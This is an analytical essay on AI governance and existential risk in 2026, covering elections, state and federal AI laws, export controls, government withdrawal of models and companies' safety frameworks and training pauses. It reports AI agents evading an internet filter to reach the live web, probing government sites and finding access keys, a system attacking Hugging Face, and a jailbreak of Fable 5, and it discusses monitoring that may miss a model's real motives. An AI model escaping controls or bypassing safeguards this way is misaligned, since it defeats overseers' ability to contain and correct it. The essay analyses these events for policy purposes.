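Gage counts three competitive races that Leading the Future entered in November, and its candidates lost all three. The largest was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million, according to press accounts, to support the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" during the race. The other two losses were in House districts in Montana and North Carolina. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts South Carolina as the network's only competitive race. On either count, there are too few races to measure the effect of the network's spending.

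The Democrats won by a landslide, gaining more than 40 House seats, and this explains most of the results at least as well as AI does. Public First supported candidates of both parties who were open to regulation. Of the candidates Gage names, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. If support for AI safety had been decisive, the Republicans should have done better. All ten candidates the populist groups targeted in the general election lost, but most of those were Republicans too.

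Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, was one of Public First's winners and will represent San Francisco in the House. His career is some evidence that a politician can fight the AI industry for years in its home state and still win elections. But San Francisco is heavily Democratic, so his victory is weak evidence of how a similar candidate would do in a closely divided district.

### Data centres and public opinion

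Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres, which house the computers that companies use to train and run AI. The industry lost all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. These votes are better evidence of public opinion than the congressional races, because people voted on a specific question instead of choosing between parties.

However, the measures were about data centres, not whether AI might cause a catastrophe. A resident can oppose a data centre because it might raise electricity bills, use scarce water or spoil a view, and still want the newest AI model on their phone. The measures were also local, and probably more common where people were already angry. Gage notes that nearly 20 of the 41 were in Ohio.

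In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined two subjects, and people often call an issue important without changing their vote because of it. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local contests. The poll is still evidence against the view that safety laws fail because voters don't want them. In the United States, voters' hostility to the AI industry now seems to exceed legislators' willingness to restrict it, as the objection about concentrated interests predicts.

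Limits on data centres could affect existential risk by accident. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans might affect about 45 per cent of planned growth in US data centre capacity. Less computing power could slow the development of more capable models and give safety researchers more time. But companies might build elsewhere in the country or abroad, or shift some of their existing computers from serving customers to training new models. A town council that rejects a data centre can't control which of these happens.

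### What the next Congress might pass

Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act and would require testing and government approval for the most powerful models. Democrats will control both chambers. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought they might hold 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. With 56 senators, they would need only four Republican votes to reach the 60 usually needed to overcome a filibuster.

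President Trump would still have to sign it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. By Hashim's figures, 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives would have to vote against Trump. Hashim thinks Trump might sign because he hates losing and because AI companies, worried about a Democratic president in 2029, are likely to soften their opposition. This is a reasonable guess about how Trump would react to an election, but it is much weaker evidence than a vote or a signature.

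Democrats also disagree about what to pass. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) describes progressives who want bans on new data centres and protection for workers, others who would begin with the disclosure rules that California and New York already have, and a third group that supports independent audits and limits on chip exports. It quotes a party insider as saying, "There is no plan." A majority that can't agree on a bill could leave the existing law in place even if the industry stopped lobbying.

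Trahan plans to strengthen the FRONTIER Act. The new version would give independent evaluators a permanent place inside the largest AI companies and make developers report near misses. The government could order a company to correct specific problems or pause a model if the company failed to reduce catastrophic risk adequately. The strong form of the objection is that a rich industry will block costly limits like these. If Congress passes the law and officials use these powers against a profitable model, the objection will look much weaker.

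### From laws to lower risk

The laws that states have already passed are a political achievement, but they have probably had little effect on existential risk so far. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would do little to deter a company that would lose $50 billion by delaying a product, as in the earlier example. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of $10 million a day for defying an emergency order would reach $3.65 billion in a year, which is still less than a tenth of the cost of the delay. The threat of prison for executives might therefore matter more than the fine.

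How a law defines a reportable incident matters as much as its penalties. When the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Representative Erin Houchin, speaking with its sponsors, said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had escaped its developer's testing environment that week and reached other computer systems. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, causes catastrophic damage, or involves a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company might therefore have no duty to tell California about a harmless escape, although regulators would most want that kind of warning. The FRONTIER Act would make any loss of control reportable.

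Disclosure could still help indirectly. An employee who reports a hidden danger might prevent an accident, and a legislature that receives several alarming reports might pass a stricter law. MultiState calls SB 53 a small step that policymakers can build on, and Illinois has already added audits. But a company could comply with every state law while training a model that nobody knows how to control, because none of these laws limits a model's capabilities or requires proof that it is safe.

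The first evidence about how these laws work will come from California, whose Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing annual summaries of serious incidents in 2027, and from Illinois, where audits start in 2028. A summary with no incidents will be hard to interpret, since it could mean that companies have become safer, that they failed to report something, or that nothing met the definition of a serious incident.

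## What governments do when security is at stake

While Congress debated new powers over AI companies, the executive branch used powers it already had. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models the same day, which none of the state AI safety laws would have allowed. The same administration had spent much of the previous year and a half removing restrictions on AI. It cited America's strength and security as reasons for both.

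### The argument from rivalry

The usual case against slowing AI development is that a rival country would take the lead. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, who introduced the White House's AI Action Plan in July 2025, wrote that "the AI race is America's to win". The law firm DWT (2025) describes the December 2025 order against state AI laws as an attempt to ensure that America wins the race.

The argument assumes that the leading country will gain great military and economic power, that China won't slow down if the United States does, and that a Chinese lead would be bad enough to justify some extra danger. If all three assumptions are right, the United States gives up its lead by limiting its developers and removes little risk, because Chinese developers will build the same systems slightly later. The companies in the race model of Armstrong and his colleagues face similar pressure, but a government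 also has to consider what a rival state would do with its power.

The table uses invented figures to show what the conclusion depends on. It counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 and a Chinese lead as a loss of either 10 or 2.

| Who slows down | Chance of catastrophe | Chance that China leads if there is no catastrophe | Expected loss if a Chinese lead costs 10 | Expected loss if it costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
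| Nobody | 10% | 20% | 11.8 | 10.4 |
| Only the United States | 8% | 60% | 13.5 | 9.1 |
| Both countries | 3% | 20% | 4.9 | 3.4 |

With these figures, the United States should refuse to slow down alone if a Chinese lead is more than about a twentieth as bad as a catastrophe. A strong longtermist would normally consider a Chinese lead far less bad than that, since a lead can pass to another country and extinction is permanent. But a longtermist who expects the leader to lock in its own values could consider it much worse. In both columns the best result by far is for both countries to slow down, which would require each to have a way to check that the other had done so.

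The premise that delay means losing the lead is weaker for short delays than for long ones. A country several months ahead can test a model for a few extra weeks and stay ahead. The argument is also convenient for companies that want no delay.

### Chips for China

Rivalry can also justify restrictions if they apply to the rival. Training the most capable models takes many thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. In 2022 the US government began limiting which of these chips Nvidia could sell to China, and in 2025 it partly reversed those limits.

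| Date | Decision | Effect on exports |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bars sales of the most advanced AI chips to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Extends the ban to slower chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with it | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issues the AI diffusion rule, which would cap exports to most of the world | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China | Tighter |
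| May 2025 | Announces the end of the AI diffusion rule before it takes effect | Looser |
| July and August 2025 | Allows H20 sales, in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Allows sales of the much more powerful H200, in return for 25% | Looser |

Nvidia estimated that the licence requirement of April 2025 would cost it up to $5.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, used America's rivalry with China to argue for selling chips there. He said that the controls were helping Nvidia's Chinese competitor Huawei, and that America would be stronger if Chinese developers kept using American chips. Huang met President Trump in July, and within days Nvidia said that the government had promised it licences.

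Lobbying probably wasn't the only cause. China had restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals that American manufacturers need, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 sales were part of a deal to resume those exports. Taking a share of the revenue also gave the US government a financial interest in exports. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, partly to help domestic chipmakers, so Nvidia sold fewer than it had hoped.

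The Commerce Department said it dropped the AI diffusion rule because the rule "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* noted that the administration had promised a replacement without settling its form or date. Congress has been no firmer. In late 2025 the Senate approved a requirement that chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Microsoft supported it, but Nvidia opposed it and Congress left it out of the final defence bill.

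Enforcement has weakened too. By July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025. This was the longest gap since 2008, according to figures cited by S&P Global (2026). The gap began around the time Trump and President Xi agreed to a trade truce, so diplomacy explains it at least as well as pressure from companies.

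It isn't clear that strict chip controls would lower existential risk. They could help by lengthening America's lead, if its developers used the extra time for safety work. They could also make China more hostile and an agreement harder to reach. The reversals are better evidence about politics, because even a restriction the government considered vital to security gave way within months when it cost a rich company billions and got in the way of a trade deal.

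### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The Defense Department has refused to let a supplier limit what it does with AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording, and the company refused.

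The department then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 6 March it ordered the company's products removed from its systems within 180 days, according to the court's opinion as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). The decision also stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

The department had relied on two legal grounds, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. In August a federal judge in California held that the department had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority accepted the department's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude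 to stop it from performing tasks the contract allowed. The department can therefore continue to remove Claude, and Anthropic has said it is considering further review.

A customer may reasonably reject a product if the supplier wants a veto over its use. But besides buying from someone else, the department restricted what its contractors could use. It also had another supplier available. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

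Neither of Anthropic's two prohibitions limits how capable AI may become, so the dispute matters little for the risk that humanity loses control of AI. The prohibitions matter more for the risk of a permanent dictatorship, because a ruler with automated weapons and constant surveillance of everyone would depend much less on the loyalty of soldiers and police. A law against such uses would need the support of the government whose power it limits, and in this case the government fought a company for months to avoid a contract term.

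### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The White House drafted an order on testing such models before their release, but in May Trump postponed signing it because he worried that the policy might weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some industry officials wanted 14 days and that the final order allowed 30. Concern about rivalry may have helped to shorten the review, but it did not prevent it.

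Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

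### How two models disappeared for nineteen days

One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive work. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented. Because Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality, it shut both models down for everyone. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of users.

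The concern arose from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

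Anthropic had an interest in making the danger look small, and the government has not published evidence that would settle the matter. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a congressional committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He also said there had been no interagency review and that the law required none.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, dedicated staff and computing power for testing. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

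On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the limit at around 20 and reported that the government had to approve each customer, a requirement OpenAI had not expected. OpenAI wrote that it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default". The government cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July.

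### Licensing without a licensing law

Nobody is known to have ordered OpenAI to wait. But two weeks earlier Commerce had shown what it could do to a competitor, and Kessler later told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route. Conner argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

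The threat explains the companies' conduct better than the order's legal force does. A mandatory permit system would need a statutory basis, and the order doesn't cite one, as Just Security pointed out when Trump signed it. A company could challenge a refusal in court and might win, but by then its competitors might have released two or three newer models.

Outsiders can't check how the White House reviews AI models before release. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) asks which models the review framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. When the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, officials withheld all 30 records they had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*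 (2026). In June, the administration reportedly told the government's own evaluators to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

The secrecy favours large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials showed the framework to the biggest developers and largely left out open-source developers. Stigler's theory that established firms benefit from strict rules may therefore apply here, although the firms didn't ask for this system and OpenAI objected to it.

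### Whether the new power reduces existential risk

In June, the US government showed that it can stop a valuable AI product very quickly. That speed matters if a model turns out to be extremely dangerous, because a court case or new law would take far too long. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, though under a statute with a fair and open process.

However, the classified test covers cyber capabilities, which could contribute to a catastrophe but are only one source of existential risk. Review also comes shortly before release, but a model could deceive its developers or escape from their computers earlier, during training or while only employees are using it. According to an article reproduced by the AI Now Institute, the leaked parts of the framework seem to leave out many of the main concerns about AI safety.

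Restrictions on American companies also leave equivalent foreign models in use. If Anthropic's tests were right, hackers could have used Kimi K2.7 for the same work throughout the nineteen days. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework relies on voluntary cooperation, which Chinese developers have no reason to offer, and doesn't restrict open models after their release. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that define it. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) warned that limits on American releases could slow innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. The same objection about rivals applies to any restriction that only one country adopts.

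Besides safety, the arrangement gives the government access to the strongest models before the public and a say in who gets them next. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving one political party early access before an election, or holding back a company while a competitor the president has invested in goes ahead. There is no evidence that either has happened. But Just Security reports speculation that Commerce singled out Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute, and nobody outside the government can rule this out while the reasons remain secret.

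The withdrawal of Fable 5 therefore probably did little to reduce existential risk directly. Its main value is as a precedent, which could also help a government control AI for its own purposes. A law could let the government act just as quickly, with less danger of abuse, by requiring officials to publish their reasons within weeks and letting a court review them. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are one attempt at this. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, told Fortune (2026) that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Kessler expects more rules on releases but told Congress he didn't think more regulation meant more national security.

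### International promises

If two rivals could trust each other to slow down, the argument from rivalry would be much weaker. Governments have discussed AI at a series of international meetings since 2023, and the results vary widely in strength. A statement records what the participants believe. A commitment is a promise to do something specific. A checked obligation also lets others detect a broken promise and imposes serious consequences for breaking it.

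| Meeting or proposal | Result | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm | Statement |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back models whose risks they couldn't reduce enough | Commitment |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Both presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Statement |
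| Paris summit, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations supported open and inclusive AI; the United States and Britain did not sign | Statement |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, supported voluntary cooperation, mainly on spreading AI's benefits | Statement |
| Manchester Compact, proposed November 2026 | Britain wants countries to agree on human control of AI | Proposal |

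The Bletchley declaration was an achievement because China and the United States signed the same description of the danger, but it required neither of them to act. The summits then shifted their focus away from catastrophic risk. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, and the host government promoted investment in French AI. The promises made at the Seoul summit were more specific, but they came from companies, and no international body can inspect a company that breaks them.

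The agreement between Biden and Xi followed a meeting of American and Chinese officials in Geneva that May. It concerned one of the worst possible uses of AI, and it shows that rivals can agree to rule out something neither wants. But they gave up very little, since neither government had announced any plan to let a machine launch its weapons, and neither agreed to let the other inspect its command systems. A mutual limit on AI training would require each side to give up something it wants. It would also need inspectors who could tell what a data centre's chips were doing, which is harder than counting missiles.

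The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is a legally binding treaty, but countries don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. The EU's AI Act similarly excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. These exceptions are large, because the governments that wrote the rules exempted the uses that matter most to a state.

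The Manchester Compact would be more ambitious than the summit declarations if governments agreed to all of it. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to ensure that humans always keep control of AI. Britain wants the compact to cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. In 2027 it will chair the G20, whose members include the United States, China and Russia.

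The independent checks could make a statement binding, depending on who carries them out and whether those inspectors can examine military systems. Those are also the details that rival governments are most likely to remove. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), from Business Quarter, reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law. Britain would therefore be asking other countries to accept checks that it has not yet put into its own law.

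### Which version of the objection survives

A government can restrain its own AI companies even while it has a rival. In the June withdrawal, the US government took a leading company's best product off the market while describing itself as being in a race with China. Commercial power did not prevent this, and OpenAI accepted a delay without resisting.

Governments will restrain a company when they see a threat to their own security, but they resist limits that bind the state or leave a foreign rival free, so a narrower objection still holds. The same administration could therefore shut down Fable 5 over a possible hacking risk and, in another case, penalise Anthropic for refusing to allow autonomous weapons. Chip controls partly fit this pattern, although their reversal shows that a government may trade away a security measure for money or diplomatic gains.

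A measure's political feasibility depends partly on which danger officials think it addresses. A government may act within a day if it learns that a model has broken out of its developer's computers and entered military networks. It has much less reason to accept inspectors in its own laboratories or to stop training a model that its generals want, though a lasting agreement between rivals would probably require both.

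## How AI companies have behaved

AI companies can also restrain themselves without a law or trust between rival governments. The objection about powerful interests would look much weaker if a leading company gave up large profits for safety while its competitors carried on. So far the companies have adopted many cheap precautions, and in 2026 OpenAI twice stopped some of its most important work for up to two weeks after accidents. But the leading developers have weakened their promises to stop on their own if a model becomes too dangerous.

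### The pause letter and OpenAI's board

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. The institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

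No major developer announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company wasn't training GPT-5 yet, but complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Elon Musk, who had signed, launched his own AI company within months. In December Google announced Gemini Ultra and said it beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. The letter may have made the danger easier to discuss, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that May saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But the statement didn't commit them to anything, and they faced few consequences for ignoring the letter.

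In 2023 OpenAI had an unusual safeguard against commercial pressure, a nonprofit board that controlled the company and had a duty to make advanced AI benefit humanity, even at investors' expense. On 17 November the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and many of them had been expecting to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

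It isn't clear that the board was trying to slow AI development. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded that the directors fired Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. On either account, the directors had the legal power to overrule investors but couldn't use it once the staff could take jobs elsewhere. A board that tried to halt a profitable training run for a year might face the same threat.

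### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect them from theft. The commitments carried no penalties, and the White House set up no system to monitor them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each indicator, they looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 per cent of them and settled the rest by discussing them with their co-authors.

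The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. Scores also varied greatly between promises.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 100% |
| Share information about risks through an industry forum or similar body | 44% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
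| Protect model weights from theft | 17% |
| Share safety information with the government | 12.5% |

Every company described what its models can do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to give the government non-public safety information. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, although a thief who steals a model's weights can run it without its safeguards. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 per cent for this promise, but only 17 per cent is consistent with the company scores it describes.)

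These results fit the prediction that companies adopt cheap safeguards willingly and neglect expensive ones. However, a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security secret. Some of the eleven also develop few models of their own. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the largest American developers, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten. The study can't show how much the promises changed what companies did, because they might have done the same things anyway.

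### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute now grades AI companies on their safety practices twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents and the companies' survey answers, with a cut-off of 3 June. The table gives each company's overall grade and its grades in the two areas that matter most here.

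| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

OpenAI had received a C+ overall in the previous edition, and xAI and DeepSeek had each received a D. Only Meta's grade rose. The reviewers set their own weights and graded against absolute standards, and two of them founded campaign groups, so another panel could have given higher or lower grades on the same evidence. Hostility to the industry is a weaker explanation for the ranking, because the panel found large differences between companies.

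Some of the index's findings concern what companies have written, which anyone can check. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or cancelled promises to pause unilaterally if they approached dangerous levels of capability. They also found that five companies had published or expanded safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers the risks it must address under California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. Legal pressure therefore seems to have produced fuller documents while competition weakened the promises to pause.

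### What the frameworks say about careless rivals

A promise to stop is most expensive when a rival carries on without safeguards. The main safety frameworks have changed on exactly this point.

| Company | Early version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause if the required safeguards aren't ready, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | October 2024: may lower its safeguards if another developer reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. February 2026: will delay development if it leads the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe significant |
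| OpenAI | December 2023: stop developing a model if its risk remains critical despite safeguards; no exception for rivals | April 2025: may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put development on hold or take further precautions if safeguards aren't ready; no exception for rivals | February 2025: may make its safeguards depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

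To use its exception, OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. But OpenAI makes all these judgements itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders may reject the group's advice, though a board committee oversees their decisions.

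Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended its 2026 change, telling Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead. If only the careful companies stop, the least careful one sets the pace, and the others lose their influence over the industry and the advanced models they use for safety research. Russell, who had signed the pause letter and was one of the index's reviewers, criticised the industry as a whole. In a comment published with the index, he said that companies once promised to release new systems only with adequate safeguards and now plan to release them even if they are demonstrably unsafe. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse its 2026 change.

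The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy justified lower safeguards on the ground that its own model would add little to a risk that a rival had already created. This argument is fairly good for some kinds of misuse. If terrorists can already get instructions for a weapon from one model, a second model with the same knowledge may not help them much more. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because each uncontrolled model can cause its own disaster. If each has an independent 2 per cent chance of doing so, two models create a 3.96 per cent risk, so the second company to abandon its safeguards would add almost as much risk as the first.

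A company can still do more good by keeping a conditional promise than by breaking an absolute one. In the early frameworks, companies may have promised more than they could deliver against determined competitors, which would make the later frameworks more honest. But the changes match the race models' predictions, since each one loosens a promise that bound only one company.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

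In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described new kinds of failure in a model the company had trained for long tasks. Staff had been using the model, and OpenAI paused access because its earlier tests had missed the failures. That month the public also learned that an OpenAI system had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI blocked its most capable models from research projects that could run code or use tools with a path to the internet, then restored the projects one by one.

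On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its framework. Eleven days later, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. But many research projects remained on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was to wait for more evidence that models of this kind were behaving as intended.

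OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had not previously covered every training run in which models use tools. Detectors now look for suspicious activity inside the model and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. These are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes, and staff must pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the system relies partly on models' written reasoning, which doesn't always reveal their real motives. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to reduce that problem. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used to run the models it covers. Monitoring requires that extra computing even after a pause ends, so it may be better evidence of restraint than the pause itself.

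OpenAI prepared to release Astra despite the August pause. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level and described the safeguards it would use for the release.

The next pause followed an accident on 20 September. OpenAI had given an agent a search task and an offline copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filter meant to block internet addresses, reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company stopped that training run and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. In one case they had found keys to a Department of Education data service, but they obtained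 only public information.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the accident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The wider halt lasted less than eleven days because OpenAI had at first stopped only the affected run. No regulator is known to have ordered the halt. Asked about AI dangers that week, President Trump said the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes", according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

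OpenAI then changed how it works. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes frontier training without live internet access and a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company's strongest models continually test the barriers around them. Models must pass a review before moving from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI has also begun writing safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says these can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The September accident shows why, since the safety case for that training run relied on the assumption that the model couldn't reach the internet.

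Anthropic did not pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might make a pause necessary. That may be true, but a company that wants to keep training has an obvious reason to believe it. Anthropic has accepted other costs. Its dispute with the Defense Department lost it a contract that was small for a company of its size, but also put its sales to defence contractors at risk.

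### The proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the company and its competitors agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limit would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future.

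*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want a shared rule because, they argue, careful companies would otherwise fall behind, which is the reason the race models would suggest. It also quotes them as saying that the September pause had "a real competitive cost", though they gave no figure.

A shared limit needs a shared measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed a week earlier. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. At each point in a test text, the model gives a probability p to the word fragment that actually comes next. The average of −ln p over the whole text is called the loss, and

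perplexity = e^loss

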